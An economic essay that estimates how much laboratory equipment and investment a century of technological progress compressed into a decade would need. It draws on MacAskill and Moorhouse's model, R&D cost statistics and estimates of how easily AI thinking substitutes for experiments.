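# Physical capital and the feasibility of a technology explosion

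## What a technology explosion is and how capital is measured against world output

A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. The usual benchmark is a century's worth of progress within ten years, and the most often proposed cause is artificial intelligence that can do the work of human researchers. But research and production also need physical equipment, such as laboratories, data centres, robots and power plants, which must be built and paid for out of world output.

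In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the speed of a technology explosion by compressing the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. (William MacAskill is a philosopher and Fin Moorhouse a researcher; both work at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) On this schedule, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask readers to imagine that the progress they would expect by 2125 instead happens within ten years.

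They use "technological progress" broadly, to cover scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as new machines. The broad definition matters because a century of progress that came mostly from mathematics and software would need much less equipment than a century of progress in medicine and energy.

### Three explosions

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, driven partly by AI doing AI research. Better software gives developers more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%.

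A technology explosion is a speed-up in progress across science and engineering. It is broader than an intelligence explosion and doesn't strictly require one. In the more cautious of the two scenarios below, AI research never becomes self-sustaining, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still estimate more than a century of progress in a decade.

An industrial explosion is a rapid, sustained expansion of physical production that begins once machines can build more machines with little human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to one, because AI researchers would improve robots until robots could run mines and factories. If the industrial explosion went far enough, it would produce explosive growth, which economists commonly define as world output growing more than 30% a year.

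The expected order is an intelligence explosion, then a technology explosion, then an industrial explosion. But if a century's worth of research needs far more equipment than the world has, the technology explosion may have to wait for at least part of the industrial explosion it was expected to cause.

### How much more research a century in a decade would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple version of what economists call an idea production function, which relates the pace of progress to the amount of research. In its standard form it looks like this:

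growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and c is a constant. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. The first, λ, is between 0 and 1 and represents the "stepping on toes" effect, in which teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The second, β, is above zero and represents "fishing out", in which researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort. In models of this kind, called semi-endogenous growth models, progress keeps a steady pace only while research effort keeps growing.

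With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or double about once a year.

A rough calculation (not the paper's own) gets close to the figure of 600 and shows why a tenfold speedup takes much more than ten times the research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 50 over a century. Suppose the world needs all of that growth just to keep progress steady as discoveries get harder. By the end of the compressed decade, researchers face problems that would normally have come up after a century. Maintaining today's pace on those problems takes 50 times today's effort, and going ten times as fast takes ten times that, or 500 times today's effort. Allowing for researchers duplicating each other's work pushes the figure higher.

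The number of AI researchers might grow 600-fold in ten years, which would be impossible for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their ten years at what they call parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking that human researchers do. They consider parity likely by 2045, so the ten years need not start soon.

In their conservative scenario, developers reach parity just as shortages of electrical power stop them from making training runs any larger, and there is no self-sustaining software loop. Two things continue to improve:

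- Algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, or roughly 10,000 times over the decade.
- The computing power available for running AI systems doubles each year, which makes about 1,000 times over the decade.

Multiplied together, these give a fivefold rise in AI research effort each year and a ten-million-fold rise in ten years. In the model this is enough for more than three hundred years' worth of progress. The aggressive scenario, in which parity comes early and the software loop works, has effort growing 25-fold a year, for a total factor of about a hundred trillion. (Elsewhere in the paper they give ten billion as the low end, which doesn't match their own table. Nothing much hangs on it, since ten million already exceeds 600 by a factor of more than 16,000.)

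That margin protects the conclusion against quite large errors. If effort grew by a factor of 2.2 each year instead of 5, it would still rise more than 2,600-fold. The model itself is a more serious source of doubt, because it extrapolates to ten million times today's research effort, far outside the range in which anyone has observed the returns to research. It also treats a more efficient algorithm as equivalent to more scientists.

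It also treats thinking as the only input. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs experiments, lab equipment and pilot plants, and that adding more thinking without more of these becomes less and less useful. They argue that better-planned experiments and progress in fields that need little equipment would make up for much of the shortage, and they raise the required increase in effort by another factor of ten to be safe.

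AI thinking also depends on physical capital. A thousandfold rise in computing power over ten years would require many new chips, buildings to house them and power stations to run them, though spending would rise less than a thousandfold because chips improve. Without any new hardware, the conservative scenario would leave only the 10,000-fold gain from algorithms. That still exceeds the 600-fold threshold, provided that AI researchers can keep improving algorithms without more computers to test them on.

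How much equipment a century of progress would require, and whether the world could afford it, are open questions. Answering them requires comparing capital with output.

### Stocks, flows and the growth of capital

Physical capital is the stock of buildings, machines, vehicles, computers and infrastructure that people use in production. World output, or gross world product, is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Output is a flow, so its unit is dollars per year, while capital is valued in dollars at a single moment.

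Comparing the stock of capital directly with annual world output can mislead, because the capital can be bought over several years. If research needed an extra $6.4 trillion of equipment, the total would be about 5% of annual world output. Spread over ten years, the purchase would take about 0.5% of output each year, plus a growing amount to replace equipment that wears out.

The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, so a ratio of 3 means that the stock is worth three years of output. The investment rate is the share of a year's output that goes into new capital, including replacements. The depreciation rate is the share of the capital stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

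Write K for the capital stock, Y for annual output, s for the investment rate and δ for the depreciation rate. Over a year, the economy adds sY of new capital and loses δK of old capital. The change in the stock is therefore sY − δK. Dividing by K turns this into a growth rate:

growth of capital = investment rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any economy, automated or not. Capital can grow faster only if the economy invests more of its output, gets more output from each dollar of capital, or makes its capital last longer.

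### The current size of the world economy

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October that world output would exceed $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's country ranking, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The United States and China together account for more than 42% of the total. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives a slightly lower April projection of $126.3 trillion for 2026, up from $118.2 trillion in 2025. The World Bank's 2025 figure is almost the same, at $118.4 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

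These figures convert national currencies at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity adjusts for the lower prices of many goods and services in poorer countries, and gives a much larger figure for the world economy, $222.8 trillion for 2026 in the IMF tables. Market rates are the better choice for chips, turbines and machine tools, which firms buy across borders at broadly similar prices. They are a worse guide to the cost of buildings, because construction relies on local labour.

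Investment and capital are harder to measure than output. Statisticians usually estimate a capital stock by adding up decades of past investment and subtracting an assumed amount of wear. The estimate depends on how much wear they assume and which assets they include, and including housing changes it a lot. The last four rows of this table are based on round-number assumptions, not official statistics.

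| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2026 | $128 trillion | IMF forecast of October 2026, from Voronoi |
| Investment per year | $32 trillion | Assumes 25% of output |
| Capital stock | $384 trillion | Assumes three years' output |
| Depreciation per year | $19 trillion | Assumes 5% of the capital stock |
| Net addition to capital per year | $13 trillion | Investment minus depreciation |

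One can at least check that the assumptions fit together. In the identity, 25% divided by 3 is 8.3%, and subtracting 5% for depreciation leaves capital growing at 3.3% a year. In an economy whose capital-output ratio is roughly stable, capital and output grow at about the same rate. The IMF's growth figures are 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). (These rates leave out price changes. The jump in dollar output between 2025 and 2026 is larger because it also reflects inflation and movements in exchange rates.)

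The check doesn't prove that each assumption is right, because errors can cancel. A capital-output ratio of 4 with depreciation of 3% gives almost the same growth rate but implies a capital stock of $512 trillion. Any estimate that depends on the size of the existing stock is at least this uncertain.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. Something that grows continuously at a rate g multiplies by e^(gT) over T years. It doubles when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is T = 0.69 ÷ g, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At the IMF's 3.1% for 2026, world output would double in 0.69 ÷ 0.031, or about 22 years.

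The IMF states growth as a percentage change from one year to the next rather than as a continuous rate. The difference is negligible at 3% growth but matters at the speeds discussed for a technology explosion. For example, something that doubles every year has a year-on-year growth rate of 100% but a continuous growth rate of 69%.

A 600-fold rise in research effort over ten years means a doubling about every 13 months, while the world's capital stock, growing at 3.3% a year, doubles about every 21 years. Research equipment is only one part of that stock, so a society can expand it much faster than the whole by moving investment towards it, but it can't speed up the growth of every part at once this way.

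Expanding everything at once takes a higher investment rate, more output per dollar of capital, or both. If the world raised its investment rate from 25% to 50% and nothing else changed, annual investment would equal 16.7% of the capital stock. Subtracting the 5% needed to replace worn-out capital leaves growth of 11.7% a year, which would double the stock in about six years. Doubling the investment rate more than triples the growth rate because replacement still takes 5% of the stock, so all the extra investment adds new capital.

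That example is weak because it assumes nothing else changed. When firms add machines much faster than they can find workers to operate them, each new machine adds less output than the one before. The capital-output ratio then rises and growth slows again, even if investment stays at 50%. The ratio could hold steady if machines also operated, repaired and built other machines. Most of the very high growth rates in the literature depend on this condition, called full automation.

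## How much physical capital research uses

The world's current research budget is a starting point for estimating how much equipment a century of progress would need. Statistical agencies call this spending research and development (R&D), which covers basic science, applied research and the development of new or improved products.

### What the world spends on research

The world spent 1.92% of its output on R&D in 2023, up from 1.71% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The World Intellectual Property Organization puts the share at 1.48% in 2000. Research spending grew about 4.9% a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, faster than the economy as a whole.

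The share of GDP spent on research and development varies widely between countries. In 2024 it averaged 2.7% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and was 6.8% in Israel and 5.1% in South Korea (OECD, 2026). Most developing regions spend less than 1%.

The OECD also estimates that global R&D spending may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024, measured at purchasing power parity. Dividing that by world output of $128 trillion, which is measured at market exchange rates, would overstate research's share at 3%. The choice of method matters especially for China, whose research spending is about equal to American spending at purchasing power parity but about half as large at market exchange rates. Applying research's 1.92% share of output to the $128 trillion is safer and gives about $2.5 trillion a year.

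### What the money buys

Most R&D spending pays for people. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) publishes a detailed cost breakdown of business R&D, which totaled $722 billion in 2023, according to its *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Businesses do about three quarters of American R&D, based on the national total in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

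The table groups the 2022 costs listed in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*.

| Type of cost, US business R&D, 2022 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, including stock and temporary staff | 473 | 68% |
| Materials and supplies | 46 | 7% |
| Depreciation of buildings, equipment and other assets | 23 | 3% |
| Leases and rent | 11 | 2% |
| Equipment charged in full in the year of purchase | 11 | 2% |
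| Purchased services, royalties and licences | 27 | 4% |
| Other | 102 | 15% |

Materials, depreciation, leases and equipment add up to 13% of the total. The share is 16% in manufacturing and 9% in other industries. The overall share was also 13% in 2023, based on NCSES's figures for research that companies funded themselves plus the figures for research funded by outsiders in its *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. American businesses spent about $339,000 on R&D per R&D employee that year, according to NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*, so roughly $45,000 per employee went on physical things.

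The 13% needs adjusting before it can be used with the world figure of 1.92%. The American survey counts depreciation, which spreads the cost of a building or machine over its life. The world figure counts capital spending in the year it happens, according to Our World in Data's notes on the indicator. NCSES reports that in 2022 businesses spent $36 billion on long-lived research assets and recorded $23 billion of depreciation. Counting that spending instead of the depreciation raises the physical share to about 15%.

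That 15% is the best available estimate, but there are several reasons to treat it as rough:

- Capital spending varies from year to year. NCSES recorded $53 billion in 2021, almost half as much again as in 2022.
- Some of the "other" costs and purchased services probably pay for physical things too, such as rented computing. If all of them did, the share would be about 32%.
- The survey leaves out universities and government laboratories, which run many of the largest scientific instruments. If they spent a third of their money on physical things, the share for the whole country would be about 19%.
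- American businesses may not be typical. Where researchers earn less, equipment is likely to be a larger part of the cost.

Materials such as chemicals, metals and test parts aren't strictly capital, because researchers use them up. But someone still has to produce them, so a budget for physical inputs should include them. Durable equipment and buildings alone account for about 8% of spending.

### Differences between fields

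The 15% figure is an average, and fields differ widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers in these fields can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller speedups in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

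Mathematics is at the cheap end. A mathematician needs pay, an office and a computer, so a large increase in mathematical research would need little new equipment apart from the computers that run the AI mathematicians. Software is the closest commercial equivalent with cost data. In research that outsiders paid for in 2023, depreciation was only 1.5% of costs at software publishers, against 3.4% at makers of semiconductors and other electronic components and 4.0% at pharmaceutical companies, according to NCSES. (These percentages leave out materials and leases, so they are useful for comparing industries but not as estimates of the full physical share.)

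Drug companies spent $8.2 billion on long-lived research assets in the United States in 2023, which was 22% of the total for all businesses and more than any other industry that NCSES lists separately. Human trials also slow drug development, because each trial has to run until the disease and the treatment show their effects, and buying more laboratories doesn't shorten that time.

Particle physics depends on equipment to an extreme degree. Its main experiments need accelerators that cost billions of dollars, and governments usually pay for them, so this spending hardly appears in a survey of businesses. A single accelerator serves thousands of researchers. More theorists would help plan experiments and interpret data, but testing a theory at higher energies may still require a new accelerator.

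In chip manufacturing, the cost of research is hard to separate from the cost of production. Semiconductor and electronic component makers spend 25.8% of their sales on R&D, the highest ratio among the manufacturing industries that NCSES lists. The low depreciation figure for their research may understate how much physical capital it uses, because a chipmaker has to test a new process on equipment very similar to its production equipment, and may do so in an existing factory.

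Training AI models is also expensive, but its main physical inputs are computers and electricity. The information industry, which includes software publishing and data processing, spent $7.8 billion on long-lived research assets in 2023. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI research now, because AI developers have bought far more computers since then. It also isn't obvious how much of a data centre counts as research when a company uses it both to train models and to serve customers.

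So 15% could be well off in either direction, depending on which fields a compressed century drew on most.

### Inventing a technology and installing it

All of the figures so far are for inventing things. Putting an invention to use across an economy costs far more. Inventing the jet airliner took wind tunnels, prototypes and test flights, but bringing it into widespread use took thousands of aircraft, as well as airports, fuel depots and repair shops.

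American businesses that performed or funded R&D spent $910 billion on capital in 2023, of which only $38 billion, or 4%, was for research. For the world, taking 15% of 1.92% gives physical research spending of about 0.3% of output, or $370 billion a year. That is just over 1% of the world's annual investment, which is $32 trillion if it invests 25% of output, as assumed earlier.

This distinction makes a technology explosion look much more feasible. Producing a century's worth of inventions in ten years doesn't require building a century's worth of factories, roads and power stations in those ten years. For example, a single working fusion reactor would count as technological progress even though it would add little to the world's electricity supply.

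But inventing and installing aren't fully separate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by about the same factor each time cumulative production doubles. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is about 17 doublings, with the price falling roughly 27% each time. Some of this improvement came from laboratories, but some came from what people learned by making and installing many panels, and little of that learning appears in R&D statistics.

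Researchers also rely on industries that other customers pay for. Laboratories can buy powerful computers cheaply because billions of people's phone and laptop purchases pay for the chip factories. If a compressed century needed instruments built with technologies that no one had yet installed on a large scale, the research budget would have to cover some of the factories too. The budget below leaves out that cost, so it is closer to a minimum than a full estimate of what inventing would cost.

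### The bill for a century of research

This is a rough calculation, not a published estimate, of what the physical inputs for a century of research would cost. It uses round numbers on the high side: research takes 2% of output, a third of that is physical, and output grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year. Physical research spending is then 0.67% of each year's output.

The total depends on whether one adds up the past hundred years or the next hundred. Write r for research's share of output, p for the physical share of research spending and g for the growth rate of output. Measured in years of today's output, the two bills are:

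past century = r × p × (1 − e^(−100g)) ÷ g

coming century = r × p × (e^(100g) − 1) ÷ g

With the round numbers, the past century's cost is 0.0067 × 31.7, or about 0.2 years of today's output. Spread over ten years, that is about 2% of today's output each year. The coming century's cost is 0.0067 × 636, or about 4.2 years of today's output, which is 42% a year over the same ten years.

Using the measured values, 1.92% for research and 15% for the physical share, reduces both costs by more than half. The table adds a third case, in which the world repeats this year's research spending a hundred times.

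| Which century of research | Round numbers: share of today's output per year for ten years | Measured values: share of today's output per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Past century | 2% | 0.9% |
| A hundred years at today's spending | 7% | 3% |
| Coming century | 42% | 18% |

With measured values, the past century's cost is about $1.2 trillion a year and the coming century's is about $23 trillion a year. The first is less than a tenth of what the world now adds to its capital stock each year after replacing what wears out. The second is almost three quarters of everything the world now invests each year, including replacements.

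This estimate of the past bill is probably still too high, because research took a smaller share of output in earlier decades. Applying WIPO's figure for 2000 to the whole century would lower the estimate from 0.09 to 0.07 years of output. The correction is small because the economy has grown so much that about half of the bill falls in the last 22 years.

### Why the two answers differ

Spending on research equipment over the coming century would be about 20 times that of the past century. Research takes the same share of output in both, so the whole difference comes from economic growth. At 3% a year, output a century ago was about a twentieth of today's, and output a century from now would be about 20 times today's.

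Which cost estimate is right depends on why research spending has to grow. If each new discovery took no more effort than the last, today's research budget would be enough to sustain today's pace of progress. A century of progress would then cost a hundred times this year's spending, or about 3% of output a year over the decade. That would be expensive compared with what the world now spends on research, but easy to afford.

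MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume this, because their model includes the "fishing out" effect. Their claim is also about the progress people would otherwise expect by 2125, so the coming century's bill is the better comparison. The past century's bill is what it would cost to repeat the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 at the prices and scale of the time, which is an easier task.

Even so, 18% is only a rough measure of how much harder discoveries will get. It is based on the assumptions that society would have kept research at a constant share of output for the next hundred years and that this would have been enough to maintain the usual pace of progress. If the required research grew more slowly than output, the figure would be lower.

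Compressing a century of research into ten years might also raise the total cost of the physical capital it uses. In the idea production function from the previous section, the total stays the same if λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work, because ten times the effort then finishes the work in a tenth of the time. If λ is below 1, going ten times as fast takes 10^(1/λ) times the effort, so the total rises by a factor of 10^(1/λ − 1). With λ at 0.75, for example, the factor is about 2.2, and the cost rises from 18% of output a year to 39%. This assumes that equipment needs rise in proportion to research effort, which they might not if AI researchers coordinated their experiments well.

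Spending would also rise steeply over the decade. If progress ran at ten times its usual speed throughout, with no duplication, physical research spending would start at about 3% of today's output and reach 58% by the end of the decade, with about half of the total falling in roughly the last two years. This timing helps if the economy is growing quickly by then, because the largest costs come when there is most output to pay for them. It is a problem if equipment takes years to build or lasts a long time. For example, a machine with a ten-year life bought in year eight gives only two years of service before the decade ends, so the laboratory has paid for eight years of use that fall outside the compressed century.

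### How the bill changes with the assumptions

The bill is proportional to the physical share, so any percentage error in the share causes the same percentage error in the bill. In the next table, research stays at 1.92% of output and growth at 3%.

| Physical share of research spending | Past century, per year for ten years | Coming century, per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (durable equipment and buildings only) | 0.5% of output ($0.6 trillion) | 10% ($13 trillion) |
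| 15% (measured, US businesses) | 0.9% ($1.2 trillion) | 18% ($23 trillion) |
| 33% (close to the most that the US data allow) | 2% ($2.6 trillion) | 41% ($52 trillion) |
| 50% (equipment-heavy research) | 3% ($3.9 trillion) | 61% ($78 trillion) |

The cost for the past century is affordable in every row. For the coming century, the annual cost rises by about 12% of output for each extra ten percentage points of physical share. At the measured share of 15%, research would use most of the world's current investment. At about 20% it would use all of it, so a fairly small error in the measurement could mean that research would need more than the world now invests.

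The growth rate of research spending matters even more, because it compounds over a hundred years. With the physical share at 15%, growth of 2% a year instead of 3% would cut the coming century's bill from 18% of output a year to 9%, and growth of 4% would raise it to 39%. If spending kept growing at 4.9% a year, the rate the UN Statistics Division reports for 2015 to 2023, the bill would be about 71%. Research would then take more than 11% of output by the end of the century, so the 71% figure is better treated as a warning about extrapolation than as a forecast.

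All of these percentages are shares of today's output. If output grew by 3% a year during the compressed decade, the measured bill would average about 16% of output instead of 18%. Much faster growth would lower that share further, but part of the industrial explosion would have to come first.

The budget also assumes that AI researchers would need as much equipment for each advance as human researchers would have needed. It counts laboratory equipment but leaves out the computers that would run the AI. Pay makes up about two thirds of current research costs, and much of that would become spending on computing if AI replaced human researchers.

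## Whether more thinking can replace equipment and experiments

The assumption that AI researchers would need as much equipment as human researchers may be too pessimistic. If thinking became almost free, laboratories could plan each experiment far more carefully and get more out of the machines they already own. How much this would help depends on how easily thinking can replace equipment, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

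### A production function for research

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function. For research, the inputs are thinking and research capital:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- R is effective research effort, which sets the pace of progress in the idea production function.
- E is research capital, such as instruments, laboratories and computers for experiments.
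- L is thinking, meaning all the mental work that humans and AI put into research.
- a is capital's share of research spending today, assuming that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is a convenient way of rewriting it.

R, E and L all equal 1 today, so E = 200 means 200 times today's equipment.

To see what σ measures, suppose thinking becomes 1% cheaper compared with equipment. Laboratories will use more thinking per machine, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. At an elasticity of zero the ratio never changes, because each machine needs a fixed amount of thinking and any more is wasted. Above 1, plenty of thinking can make up for a lack of machines. Below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits the result, and effective effort has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise:

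ceiling with today's equipment = (1 ÷ a)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

### How much equipment a 600-fold rise would need

Suppose capital's share is one third. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes:

1 ÷ R = (1/3) ÷ E + (2/3) ÷ L

If a twelve-month project involves four months of experiments and eight months of thinking, and the thinking took no time, the project would still take four months. The laboratory could finish at most three times as many projects. In the same way, unlimited thinking with today's equipment raises effective effort only threefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of technological progress in a decade requires a 600-fold rise. Even with unlimited thinking, that would take 200 times today's equipment.

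At an elasticity of 1, the function becomes R = E^(1/3) × L^(2/3). With no added equipment, thinking then has to rise about 14,700-fold to raise effort 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, thinking rises ten-million-fold, which would raise effort about 46,000-fold.

The table assumes unlimited thinking. The last column repeats the cost calculation with the 15% physical share measured for American business research.

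| Elasticity | Largest rise in effort with today's equipment (share of one third) | Equipment needed for a 600-fold rise (share of one third) | Yearly cost of that equipment, share of today's output | Yearly cost if capital's share is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 600 times today's | 384% | 173% |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 200 times | 128% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 81-fold | 7.4 times | 5% | 0.3% (no added equipment) |
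| 1 | No limit | No added equipment | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Research accounts for 1.92% of world output. If a third of that pays for physical inputs, they now cost 0.64% of output a year. The 200-fold case would require 200 times as much, which would cost $164 trillion a year, or 128% of current world output.

With a 15% share, the cost falls to 26% of output, or $33 trillion a year, which is still about as much as the world now invests in everything. The cost falls so steeply because a lower share means both that research needs 90 times today's equipment instead of 200 times, and that today's equipment costs less than half as much.

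These are costs at the end of the decade, when effort peaks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the 600-fold figure from an initial jump in effort of about 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast, followed by growth of 40% a year to maintain that pace. On that path, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a share of one third, laboratories would need seven times today's equipment almost immediately. The annual cost would average about 38% of today's output over the decade, or about 8% with a 15% share.

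This treats the yearly budget as the cost of using equipment. Spending would be higher while the stock of equipment was growing, since laboratories have to buy machines before they can use them. Cheaper machines or a larger economy would make that spending easier to afford.

The elasticity matters most over a narrow range. With a share of one third, unlimited thinking can deliver the whole 600-fold rise once the elasticity passes about 0.85. With a share of 15%, the threshold is about 0.77. Determining whether research needs a vast amount of new equipment or none would require distinguishing an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 0.9, which would be hard with the available data.

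### Estimates from AI research

AI research is the best-studied case. Its main equipment is computing power, which researchers use to test new methods by training trial models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, companies that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more computing per employee, and the elasticity measures the strength of that response.

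The two versions of the model give very different estimates. In the simpler version, research uses raw computing power, and the elasticity is 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing. In the other, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate there is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

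The answers differ because computing got much cheaper while the largest models got much bigger. Relative to wages, the price of a unit of computing fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies bought more computing per employee throughout. Judged by the unit price, they were switching to the cheaper input, but judged by the experiment price, they were sticking with the more expensive one because they couldn't do without it.

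I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

 

Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results. They had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing each company used for training, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this comes close to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Their headcounts also mix researchers with sales and office staff, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements.

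A later estimate suggests the ratio could be far off, though its categories may not match those in the press report. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A wrong ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the years, both elasticities could be wrong.

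*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses individual research results instead of company accounts. It compares the performance of computer vision models with the computing they used and the researchers' skill, estimated from publication records, across 96 results on image classification and 40 on object detection. The findings imply that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on computing. The one-third share in the example is near the middle of this range. In American university science and engineering, the share spent on capital is mostly below 20%.

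They also estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other, and their estimates clustered tightly around 1. That is more encouraging than an elasticity near zero, but their formula is an approximation that works best when the true value is close to 1. Computer vision also had plenty of labelled data, and the models date from 2012 to 2021, when experiments were much smaller than they are now.

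When capital has a large share in research, a fixed stock of equipment limits progress more, but rising investment also speeds it up more. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity growth would roughly double, because laboratories can add computers faster than a country can add scientists.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right form of the function, since it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and how AI systems differ from people. They prefer to measure directly how much improvements in AI raise research productivity. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities has recently raised productivity by about 9%, while a self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15%. They add that the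 9% figure has been rising.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies the same uncertainty that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do, partly because small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also acknowledges that computing for experiments could be hard to replace, but its model doesn't include this possibility.

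Forecasters disagree too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely AI progress was to compress six years of advances into two within the next few years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

The published elasticities therefore range from about zero to 2.58, which covers every row of the table above. They also come from a period in which the ratio of thinking to computing changed by far less than a factor of ten million. The constant-elasticity function assumes that substitution stays equally easy however far the ratio moves. Substitution could well get harder, because researchers would first use additional thinking where it helps most and be left with questions they can answer only by experiment.

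### Ways around a shortage of equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to find several ways around the shortage.

One way is to make progress in the fields where equipment matters least. Overall progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. In the example, this is possible but difficult. Suppose half of all research is in fields with an elasticity of 0.5 and no new equipment. Effort in those fields can rise at most threefold, which speeds up their progress about 2.3 times after allowing for duplicated work. The other half would have to progress almost 18 times as fast for the average to be ten times as fast.

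An average can also hide large differences between fields. Most people who imagine the technology of 2125 probably think of new medicines and energy sources, and 180 years of progress in mathematics wouldn't replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the caveat that a field's share of the economy can shrink as it advances. American agriculture employed a very large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's output, because people didn't want much more food as it became cheaper to grow.

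Better experiments are a more general remedy. If equipment were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. In the function, learning ten times as much from each experiment has the same effect as having ten times the equipment. It would cut the 200-fold requirement to 20-fold, and the yearly cost from 128% of today's output to 13%.

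The elasticity already includes some of the gain from planning experiments more carefully, because that is one of the main ways researchers substitute thinking for equipment. Counting it again would exaggerate its effect. Better planning is a separate gain only if AI researchers find methods that human researchers wouldn't have found however much time they had. In AI research, for example, they might learn to predict a large model's behaviour from much smaller trials. Whitfill and Wu note that if a trial one thousandth of full size were informative enough, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Their model holds this skill constant, so an AI that kept improving at it would do better than their estimates suggest.

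Automated laboratories could also get more from existing equipment by running day and night. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot can work about five times as many hours as an employee on a 40-hour week. If every instrument were currently idle outside working hours, automation might allow about five times as many experiments, and the 200-fold requirement would fall to 40-fold. The real gain would be smaller, because large accelerators and many computers already run around the clock, and machines in constant use wear out sooner. Some experiments also have to wait for cells to grow or metal to fatigue, which robots can't speed up.

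Still, these gains multiply. If experiments were ten times as informative and laboratories ran them five times as often, the equipment needed would fall from 200 times today's amount to four times, at a cost of under 3% of output. So even an elasticity of 0.5 doesn't rule out a technology explosion, but the explosion would depend on large improvements in how laboratories use equipment, and nobody can be sure of those in advance.

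Simulation and the reuse of old data could replace some experiments. The best example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that has predicted more than 200 million three-dimensional protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. This gain is far larger than the threefold gain an elasticity of 0.5 would allow, so thinking and computing replaced laboratory work very well for this task.

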